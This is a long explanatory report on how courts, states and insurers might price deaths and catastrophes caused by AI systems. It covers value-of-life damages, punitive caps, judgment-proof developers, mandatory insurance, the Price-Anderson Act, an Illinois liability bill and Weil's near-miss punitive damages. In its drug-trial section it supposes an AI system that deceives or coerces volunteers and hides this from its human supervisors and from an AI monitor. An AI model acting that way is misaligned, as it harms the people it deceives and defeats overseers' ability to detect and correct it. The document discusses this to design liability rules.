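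They also want agencies to add grief and lost support to the VSL, and they suggest a federal commission to publish values that both courts and agencies could use. When courts and agencies value a death differently, people can end up choosing the wrong activity. Courts regulate much of the risk from driving, while agencies regulate most of the risk from flying. If courts charge less for a death than agencies do, driving looks cheaper than it should, and some people will drive when they would otherwise have flown.

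Viscusi's objection to hedonic damages applies here too, since the damages give the family far more insurance than the victim would have bought. Posner and Sunstein answer by imagining a life insurer with the right to collect the damages if a customer died. With a 1 in 10,000 risk and an award of $14.2 million, that right would be worth $1,420 per customer, and competition would force the insurer to cut the premium by about that much. Everyone at risk would then receive the money while alive.

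But life insurers do not normally have this right, and a ten-year-old is unlikely to have a policy. Most states would also have to change their laws to let an estate recover for the victim's lost life.

### Working backwards from reasonable precautions

No sum of money would make a loving parent indifferent to the death of a child, so a court that looks for such a sum will not find one. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, proposes looking instead at how much reasonable people spend to make such a death less likely. He runs the Hand formula in reverse, starting with a precaution that is only just worth taking and solving for the loss:

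L = B ÷ p

Here B is the cost of the precaution and p is how much it reduces the risk. If a reasonable person would spend at most $100 to cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, damages for a death should be $1 million.

Cooter also imagines a worker whose employer accidentally exposes him to a chemical, raising his chance of dying of lung cancer from 1% to 2%. The worker would have paid $15,000 to avoid the exposure, so damages for his death would be $15,000 ÷ 0.01, or $1.5 million. Of the $15,000, $3,000 covers expenses such as higher insurance premiums, $5,000 covers his anxiety, and $7,000 covers the risk itself, which would be worth avoiding even if he never worried about it. A court that counted only his expenses and anxiety would leave out nearly half of the $15,000.

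The method resembles the VSL, but Cooter uses the choices of a reasonable person instead of an average one, so a court could correct for people who misunderstand a risk or care too little about others. Cooter also thinks the result is fair, because it makes injurers treat a risk to other people as they would a risk to themselves.

Raising the payment would also make negligence cases more consistent. A court that finds the developer negligent for omitting the $60,000 safeguard implicitly values the death at $6 million or more, so awarding $515,000 for a child's death would be inconsistent with that finding.

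The difficulty is choosing the precaution, because different precautions can imply very different damages. A court might look at pharmacists who double-check risky prescriptions. If each check costs $500 and one check in 20,000 prevents a death, damages would be $10 million. Posner and Sunstein describe a study of bicycle helmets in which parents' purchases implied a value of $2.7 million for the life of a child aged five to nine. Cooter cites Viscusi's finding that the cost per life saved by official safety rules also varied, from $100,000 for a rule on space heaters to $72 billion for one on formaldehyde.

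Custom can be a poor guide in a new industry. If developers take little care because damages for deaths are low, a court that based damages on that level of care would keep them low. Cooter would let judges reject a careless custom, as they already can in negligence cases, but the judges would then need other evidence of what care is reasonable.

### Topping up with punitive damages

Viscusi and Hersch would leave compensation alone and make up the difference with a punitive award:

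punitive damages = VSL − compensatory damages

The developer would owe punitive damages of $12.46 million for the 40-year-old and $13.69 million for the child, which together with compensation would total $14.2 million in each case. The jury would no longer have to invent a figure, and the compensation could still serve as insurance.

But the family would still receive the extra money, so it would be over-insured unless the state took a share. Oregon, for example, keeps 70% of most punitive awards.

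A more serious problem is that few deaths qualify for punitive damages. In most states, a developer that tested its system carelessly but did not know of the danger would owe only compensation. It would pay $14.2 million only if it had acted with malice or recklessness, for example by ignoring clear warnings that the system was recommending fatal doses. Viscusi accepts this limit in the Cato Institute's *VSL Not Too High*, where he proposes using the VSL only in the "rare instances" when punitive damages are justified. His proposal would give companies a strong reason to avoid recklessness but would not raise what they pay for deaths caused by ordinary carelessness.

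### Charging for lost happiness

Pressman would let the injurer's wealth set the price instead of the victim's:

damages = happiness the victim lost ÷ happiness the injurer loses per dollar paid

Suppose the 40-year-old lost 40 units of happiness, one for each year. A nurse who caused his death would owe $800,000 if she loses one unit for every $20,000 she pays. A billionaire who loses one unit for every $2 million would owe $80 million.

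Lawyers have given the idea some attention. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Remedies*, an influential summary of the law, cites Pressman's article in its section on wrongful death, according to Pressman (2024). But an AI company has no happiness to lose, and a court could not easily use its shareholders' happiness instead, because their wealth may range from a retired teacher's to a billionaire's.

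The method could also waste money that might save more lives elsewhere. An injurer who faced an $80 million charge would be willing to spend almost that much to prevent one death. The same money would prevent 13 deaths if it were spent on safeguards like the developer's, which cost $6 million per death prevented.

### Allowing for deaths that bring no payment

Even an award of $14.2 million is too small unless the court divides it by the chance that the developer will have to pay. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out this correction in 1998, and Viscusi (2015) applies it to deaths in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. If half of deaths lead to payment, each award should total twice the VSL, or $28.4 million at the current figure. If only 10% do, it should be ten times the VSL, or $142 million.

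The right multiplier depends on how easily a family can discover what happened. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the relatives usually know which car it was, so the multiplier should be small. If a chatbot tells a man that his tumour is harmless and he dies of it, his family may never learn that he asked, so the multiplier should be larger. Viscusi adds that a company may settle earlier cases secretly, which makes it harder for later victims to learn that a product is faulty.

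Juries would find it hard to estimate the company's chance of escaping. They have to judge that chance as it stood when the company made its decision, but by the time of the trial the company has already been caught, so the chance may look small. Viscusi and McMichael (2014), in *Shifting the Fat‐Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, see little evidence that courts follow the economists' advice.

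### How far the Constitution lets punitive damages go

American courts would have trouble following it even if they wanted to. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a Utah award of $145 million in punitive damages, on top of $1 million in compensation, against an insurer that had refused to settle claims over a fatal road accident. The Court said that few awards with a ratio of punitive damages to compensation above single digits would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, the limit might be 1 to 1.

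States can set lower limits. Florida generally allows three times the compensation, which is the limit Tesla relies on in its appeal. Here is the most that the developer would pay in total at three different ratios:

| Victim | Ratio needed to reach $14.2 million | Total at 1 to 1 | Total at 3 to 1 | Total at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 40 with a family | about 7 to 1 | $3.48 million | $6.96 million | $17.4 million |
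| Child of ten | about 27 to 1 | $1.03 million | $2.06 million | $5.15 million |
| Married man of 75 | about 21 to 1 | $1.27 million | $2.54 million | $6.35 million |

If half the deaths lead to a successful claim, the developer will buy the safeguard only if it expects to pay more than $12 million for each successful claim. The only total in the table that high is the 40-year-old's at 9 to 1. Correcting fully for the missing claims would require a ratio of about 15 to 1 for him and 54 to 1 for the child.

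A limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages therefore allows the smallest increase where compensation is lowest, as with the child, even though those cases need the largest increase. A jury that awarded $70 million in compensation could add $630 million in punitive damages and still keep the ratio in single digits. Viscusi and Hersch argue that the Court should look at the total award, because companies respond to the total.

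In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court limited the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in maritime cases to 1 to 1, relying on studies of the median ratio in past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, found no sound scientific basis for this limit. Half of all awards lie above the median by definition, so being above it does not show that an award is too high.

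The Court has also been hostile to the multiplier. Utah's highest court had defended the *State Farm* award partly by saying that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A defendant could easily describe the multiplier as punishment for other people's deaths, though an economist might say that it only corrects the price of the risk.

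The limits are not absolute, though. *State Farm* left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little economic loss, which could be the case when a reckless developer's system kills a child. In *Williams*, a jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 97 to 1. Oregon's highest court upheld the award again after the Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 2009 the Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal. A family might also argue that judges should compare the punitive award with the value of the life rather than the compensation. If that value is $14.2 million, the ratio for a punitive award of $12.46 million would be less than 1 to 1.

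### Juries that award too much

Some verdicts are already far above any official value of a life. Viscusi (2004), in *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, found 64 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Two states accounted for 27 of them, and most came after 1998. Appeals courts seldom reversed these awards, but he expected the *State Farm* limits to affect more than 90% of them.

The verdict against Tesla shows how hard it is to tell whether an award is excessive. The jury valued the suffering of Naibel Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, about four times the VSL, and the total judgment against Tesla is $243 million. Suppose Dillon Angulo's injuries were as bad as a death, which is generous to the claimants. At the VSL, the harm to the two of them would be $28.4 million. The judgment would be about nine times the right amount if Tesla paid for every such crash, but about right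 if only 12% of similar crashes led to a payment. Nobody has established the true percentage, and the jury did not have to estimate it.

A company that pays one award above the VSL may not be paying too much overall, since other families may get nothing. But a company with only a few cases cannot count on high and low awards averaging out, and it may withdraw a useful product for fear of a single enormous verdict.

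The VSL may also be too low for some deaths. Viscusi describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that cut the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When researchers offered them a product that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it at any price, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. People may be overreacting to new dangers, or they may really lose more when a product turns out to be less safe than they expected. Viscusi would keep using the VSL unless researchers can show that the difference is rational.

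He is more worried that juries punish companies for thinking about safety. In one experiment, mock jurors learned that a car company's cost comparisons had also led it to make other safety improvements. Even so, 76% wanted to award punitive damages. A developer that expects this reaction may avoid writing down its calculations, or doing them at all.

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that use the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life when they study whether a precaution is worth its cost. If the study found that it wasn't, the company could use the study as evidence, but the claimant could not introduce it first. A company that rejected a precaution its study found worthwhile would lose the protection. This would suit AI developers if they can estimate their risks reasonably well. When they can't, a company could gain the protection with an optimistic guess,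 so someone outside it would need to check the probabilities.

### Penalties paid to a state

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by requiring companies to pay a civil penalty to the government. The penalty would not over-insure the family, and it could apply to ordinary carelessness. The Supreme Court's ratios for punitive damages do not apply to it, although the Constitution does forbid excessive fines. For the 40-year-old, a penalty of $12.46 million would bring the developer's total payment to the VSL.

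Actual penalties are often much smaller. In 2014, General Motors paid $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report faulty ignition switches. Viscusi counts 13 documented deaths, so the fine came to about $2.7 million per death. At the $9.1 million per life that the Department of Transportation then used, the fine would have been $118 million. Low penalties can also hold down jury awards, because judges compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct when they decide whether an award is constitutional.

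The states now suing OpenAI could make it pay a second amount, on top of whatever families collect. Florida's attorney general called the state's June lawsuit the first of its kind (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks*, 2026). The complaint refers to two shootings, according to Action News Jax, but it accuses the company of hiding risks.

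In November, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At the maximum, 5,680 violations would add up to the VSL, and a developer could easily reach that number if a court counts each misleading message to a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A developer with millions of users could owe far more in these penalties for a false safety claim that killed nobody than for a fatal error it had never made any claims about.

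*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices the state calls risky. That remedy depends on what the company gained, not on the harm it caused. If the medical developer saved $60,000 a year by going without the safeguard, giving up the $60,000 would leave it no better off than if it had bought the safeguard. If it had any chance of keeping the money, it would still gain on average by skipping the safeguard, unless damages offset that gain.

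Courts and states also need to account for the payments the other imposes. Suppose a jury adds $12.46 million in punitive damages for the 40-year-old's death, and a state then collects a penalty of the same size. The developer pays $26.66 million including compensation, nearly twice the VSL. This total is too high if every such death leads to a payment, but slightly too low if half of them do.

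## Pricing mass deaths when the defendant cannot pay

A large AI developer could easily pay $14.2 million for a single death. At that price, 1,000 deaths come to $14.2 billion, and about 70,000 come to $1 trillion. A company can lose only what it has, so raising damages beyond that amount has no further effect on its decisions.

Judged by their valuations, the leading AI companies could pay damages for a great many deaths. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) gives OpenAI's value in a November funding round. The other values in the table come from *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026), which covers Anthropic's first day on the stock market.

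| Company | Market value | Deaths it would cover at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 88,000 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 123,000 |
| SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | $1.95 trillion | 137,000 |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | 268,000 |

But market value is what investors would pay for the shares, and a company cannot use that to pay damages. Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on that first day to $1.75 trillion at the close. News that its product had killed 50,000 people would reduce its value much further.

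Cash is a safer guide to what a developer could pay. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion by selling shares (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*), which would pay for about 8,400 deaths. The $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November would pay for about 775. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, describes that round as a bridge to a public share sale, but a developer facing mass claims would find it hard to sell any shares.

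Insurance adds little to what a defendant can pay. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That would pay damages for 21 deaths, and one person who knew the policy said the cover was much smaller.

Raising the payment for each death makes the company run out of money after fewer deaths. If courts awarded $1.74 million for every death, as they might for the 40-year-old with a family, $1.25 trillion would cover about 720,000 deaths. If they awarded $28.4 million, to allow for the half of deaths that bring no payment, the same sum would cover only 44,000.

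### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay a damages award in full. Steven Shavell, one of the two economists behind the multiplier for missing claims, analysed the effect on safety in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about money chooses the level of care that minimises this sum:

cost of care + p × min(harm, assets)

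Here p is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm takes more care, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. A firm pays for the whole harm if it has enough assets, and otherwise loses only the assets it has.

Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and spending $3 billion on testing and security would halve that chance.

| | Expected loss without the care | Expected loss with the care | Saving |
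|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| A developer with $1 trillion at stake | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| A developer with $400 billion at stake | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The care is worthwhile for society because it costs $3 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. The developer, with $400 billion at stake, would save only $2 billion by taking it, so it declines. It would need more than $600 billion at stake to save more than the care costs. Threatening it with $5 trillion in damages would not change the calculation, because it could still lose only $400 billion.

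Liability gives the developer even less incentive to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose the $3 billion would instead pay for an emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Society would again save $5 billion on average, but the developer would save nothing because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it.

Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule. If a developer skipped the $3 billion of care, it would face a 1% chance of losing $400 billion, an expected loss of $4 billion, so it takes the care and avoids liability altogether. It would do the same if it had anything more than $300 billion to lose. As with low awards, this fails if courts charge a careless developer only for the extra risk, because taking care then again saves it only $2 billion, less than the care costs.

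A disaster that destroyed the company would also end its managers' careers and perhaps put them in prison, which should make some of them more careful than the formula predicts. Others may be less careful, because they are overconfident or own shares that will make them rich if the launch succeeds.

### Limited liability and bankruptcy

A company worth more than $1 trillion can put much less than that at stake by placing a risky activity in a subsidiary. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but creditors cannot take their other assets. This rule also protects a parent company, because it is a shareholder in its subsidiary. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had spread his cabs across ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs tried to sue the owner himself.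 The state's highest court held that dividing the business this way was not enough to make him personally liable.

An AI developer could try the same thing by having a small subsidiary run its most dangerous system. This might fail if the parent company trained the model, because victims could then sue the parent for its own carelessness.

Owners can also take money out of a company before the claims arrive. Members of the Sackler family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, in the decade or so before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

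In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre, are paid first. The victims share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. Suppose a developer owes $1 trillion in damages, has assets that would sell for $400 billion and owes $150 billion to secured lenders. The victims would share $250 billion, and a family with an award of $14.2 million would receive about $3.6 million.

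Victims can recover much less than their claims are worth. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust took over the claims against it. So many people fell ill that for years the trust has paid only about 5% of the value it assigns to each claim, because it also has to keep money for people whose cancers doctors have not yet found.

### Bhopal and the September 11 fund

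Two mass settlements show how far the price of a death can fall or rise when someone has to pay for thousands of deaths at once.

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. The Indian government passed a law making itself the victims' only representative and sued in New York for about $3 billion, but the judge sent the case back to India. In February 1989, India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million.

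The court explained its method three months later. It estimated how many people had died or suffered each type of injury, and multiplied each number by a typical award. It assumed 3,000 deaths, at 100,000 to 300,000 rupees each, or roughly $6,500 to $20,000 at the time. The Indian government later counted 5,295 deaths, and campaigners think the true number is several times higher. In 2023 the court refused the government's request for more money. Even if the whole $470 million had gone to the families of those 5,295 people, each family would have received less than $90,000.

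Union Carbide survived and could have paid more, so it was not judgment-proof. It benefited because Indian awards were low, the government settled every claim at once, and the settlement total stayed fixed as the number of known deaths rose.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance and created a Victim Compensation Fund with public money. Families who accepted an award gave up the right to sue the airlines, and about 97% of the eligible families did so. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer in charge, calculated each award in three steps:

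- He estimated the income the victim would have earned, less what they would have spent on themselves. He generally did not count income above about $231,000 a year.
- He added $250,000 for the victim's own suffering and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant.
- He subtracted life insurance, pensions and similar payments that the family received because of the death.

Suppose the 40-year-old killed by the medical AI system had a wife, two children and $500,000 of life insurance. His family would receive $1.24 million for lost support, plus $550,000, minus the insurance, or about $1.29 million. The fund's actual death awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged about $2.08 million, roughly 15% of the current value of a statistical life. Feinberg later wrote that any future fund should pay every family the same amount.

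The fund paid families within about three years and did not require them to prove fault. It did nothing to make airlines more careful, because taxpayers paid for it. A government that set up a similar fund after an AI disaster would help the survivors, but developers who expected the fund would have less reason to prevent the disaster.

### Requiring developers to insure

The usual answer to the judgment-proof problem is to make firms buy insurance, as most countries do for drivers. Suppose the law required the developer to hold $1 trillion of cover. An insurer that could check the developer's precautions would charge at least $10 billion if the developer was careless and at least $5 billion if it was careful. The developer would then save $5 billion in premiums by spending $3 billion on precautions. Partial cover could also work. The developer with $400 billion of its own at stake would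 take the precautions if it had to buy more than $200 billion of cover on top of that.

This depends on whether the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charged both the same premium, the developer would lose nothing in a disaster and would have no financial reason to spend the $3 billion, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance can therefore make an activity safer or more dangerous, and studies of existing insurance mandates offer some evidence on which effect is larger.

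*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the conditions under which insurance reduces harm overall. Firms must already be too careless, for example because they lack assets, are racing for market share or have overconfident founders. Otherwise the insurer has little to correct. The insurer's efforts must also prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. The insurer can fund safety research, inspect risky firms, charge them more, make them pay the first part of any loss or refuse to cover them.

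Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who are not the company's customers. A company already has some reason to protect its customers, because they can stop buying a product that injures them, but bystanders have no such power. Critics of the idea point to insurers whose own incentives led them to set premiums too low in order to win business, or to accept completed checklists as proof of safety. Trout would therefore require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer. The requirement would exclude "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the company they cover. A captive with no outside money would leave the developer's total assets unchanged.

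Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might gain from such a law, but the conditions are sensible. The hardest to meet for AI is probably that the insurer can judge the risk. Motor insurers have data on millions of crashes, but no such data exists for AI disasters that kill 70,000 people, so the $5 billion and $10 billion premiums in the example would be guesses.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

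Some insurers, however, are responding to AI risk by excluding it from coverage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary business policies that do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for it without having charged for it. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader one.

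Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering AI. They normally make money because few customers have accidents in the same year. But three companies' models support more than 80% of business uses of AI, according to Trout and colleagues, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Last year's claims are also a poor guide to next year's, because the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

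The report predicts that policies covering AI explicitly could reach limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Those limits would be enough to cover damages for a few hundred deaths. For now, it advises insurers to exclude losses they cannot handle, such as those that spread from the failure of one model provider. This protects insurers but leaves uninsured the disasters that developers are most likely to be unable to pay for.

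A disaster could also lead insurers to withdraw cover when people need it most. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew and businesses stopped work. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, and some construction projects stopped because lenders would not finance buildings without it.

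### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and the state

No ordinary insurance market could provide $1 trillion of cover for one company. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, according to the broker Aon, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Trout and colleagues suggest several other arrangements for the largest risks.

In a mutual, companies in the same industry insure one another. Suppose four developers, each with $400 billion at stake, agree to split the cost of any disaster equally. If one of them causes $1 trillion of harm, each pays $250 billion. The $3 billion of care would save that developer only $1.25 billion on average, so it would still not choose to spend the money. But the care would save the other three $3.75 billion between them, so they would gain by requiring it for membership and expelling any member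 that refused inspections.

American nuclear companies have a similar arrangement through their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to its members' own plants and considers an industry safety institute's ratings when setting premiums. AI developers would find this harder to copy because they would have to show their safety work to competitors, and competition law might limit what they could agree on. A disaster at one developer could also frighten investors away from all four, just when each needed to raise $250 billion.

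A catastrophe bond raises the money in advance. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust for three years, and the developer would pay them interest for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happened, the trust would pay the victims and the investors would lose their money. If it didn't, the investors would get the $1 billion back. The money would still be there if the developer went bankrupt, and the interest rate would give the public an estimate of the risk from investors who stood to lose money if they got it wrong. But the disaster is hard to define. A storm's wind speed is easy to measure, while lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI system caused an epidemic. The market is also small. All the catastrophe bonds in the world totaled roughly $60 billion at the end of 2025, enough to pay for about 4,200 deaths.

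The remaining option is for the state to pay. After insurers abandoned terrorism cover, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The federal government now pays 80% of an insurer's losses from a certified attack once they pass a threshold, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year for the programme. It charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers some of the money afterwards through a surcharge on policies. Britain's version, Pool Re, collects premiums from insurers and pays the Treasury for its guarantee.

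The British approach prices risk better, because free cover gives nobody a reason to be careful. In the example, the state could insure the $600 billion of harm that the developer cannot pay. A fair annual fee would be $6 billion for a careless developer and $3 billion for a careful one. Taking care would save the developer $3 billion in fees and $2 billion on its own exposure, for a total of the full $5 billion. The state would need inspectors as good as a private insurer's and would have to resist lobbying for a lower fee.

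Damages for some disasters would exceed what any state could pay. At $14.2 million each, 10 million deaths come to $142 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Risks of this size are uninsurable, and some writers propose charging developers for near misses instead.

### The Price-Anderson Act

American law has dealt with unpayable damages before. In the 1950s, companies would not build nuclear power stations if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and, after later amendments, now provides money in layers:

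1. The operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments.
3. Above the combined total of about $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further money.

The first two layers would cover about 1,100 deaths at $14.2 million each. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not need to prove negligence. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the liability limit. It considered the fund and Congress's promise of help a fair replacement for the right to sue a company that might not be able to pay.

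The Act gives victims a more reliable source of money than an ordinary lawsuit, but it prices the risk poorly because, in the second layer, the operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than any other operator. Sharing the cost does give operators a reason to watch one another, as members of a mutual insurer do. They have not had to contribute so far, because the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million.

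A major nuclear accident could cost far more than the American fund holds. Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, and Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 disaster, about four times the size of the American fund. Tepco could not afford this alone, so the Japanese state advanced most of the money.

### The Illinois liability bill

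A bill in Illinois would have limited AI developers' liability without creating a fund. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the text of the bill, covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing or exceed a set amount of it. Their developers would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve one of two things:

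- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- an AI system acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify for the protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, though ordinary carelessness would not disqualify it. It must also have published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and followed the protocol before release.

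Under the bill, a careless developer would pay less for a larger disaster than for a smaller one. If an AI agent attacked a hospital's computers and 99 patients died, the developer would owe about $172 million, at $1.74 million per death. If one more patient died, it would owe nothing. Families elsewhere might still be able to sue under another state's law, but those in Illinois would have no claim and no fund to compensate them.

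OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that approaches like the bill's reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told legislators that it wanted a federal framework instead of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. Consistent rules would help developers, but states can adopt matching safety requirements without removing liability.

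Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and said transparency laws should keep companies accountable (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

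The Price-Anderson Act is the best precedent for such a shield, but it does not support the Illinois bill. The act limited nuclear operators' liability in return for insurance, a shared fund and easier claims for victims, while the Illinois bill required only documents from developers. Congress also acted because companies were refusing to build reactors, whereas AI developers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without any limit on their liability.

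OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer said the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the shield as support. Cunningham had earlier described the bill as OpenAI's initiative.

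The bill has stalled. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 after it missed a deadline, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page lists no later action. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which became law on 6 July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the law as requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. The audits could help an insurer or a court judge whether a developer had been careful, but they do not set aside money for the victims of a disaster.

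## Charging for a catastrophe that nearly happened

No court could collect $142 trillion from a developer whose AI system killed 10 million people, and no courts would remain if the system killed everyone. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes collecting damages before such a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of that catastrophe.

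Suppose a driver runs a red light and breaks the wing mirror of a parked car. Under Weil's approach, the driver would pay for the mirror and also for the risk of killing someone on the crossing. Most drivers can be sued after a fatal crash, so courts can wait until someone is killed to award damages for a death. But if an AI catastrophe would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, damages for that risk have to be charged before it happens.

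### The drug trial

Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers. Instead of reporting this, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides what it has done from its human supervisors and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

The company presumably believed the system would follow instructions, or would not have used it. The company was lucky to learn otherwise from one clinical trial, because a system with larger aims might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

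Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of the catastrophe is:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Suppose a developer has $400 billion at stake and could halve the risk of catastrophe by spending $700 million on safety, which would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Under ordinary damages, the developer would save only $400 million in expected damages, because it cannot lose more than its $400 billion, so it would not spend the money. If it also expected a near-miss case, the safety work would cut the punitive damages from $2 billion to $1 billion, and it would spend the money.

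A $2 billion charge is too much for a developer this large. It would lose its $400 billion in the catastrophe, so it already bears $800 million of the expected harm. A charge of $1.2 billion would cover the rest, which comes from the $600 billion that nobody could collect. This correction would hardly change the charge for a small start-up.

The court also needs to know which harms are too large for ordinary damages. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his article sets the threshold at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let companies raise it by showing that they can insure against more. If a developer had $100 billion of insurance, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and the near-miss charge would be based only on the risk of larger ones.

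### The formula

One system can injure people in several ways, and some of those injuries say more about the risk of catastrophe than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each claimant's share of the punitive damages:

share = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected cost of the harms that no court could make the developer pay for, which is $2 billion in the drug trial. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. For a participant who lost $100,000 when CT is $10 million, CP ÷ CT is 1/100.

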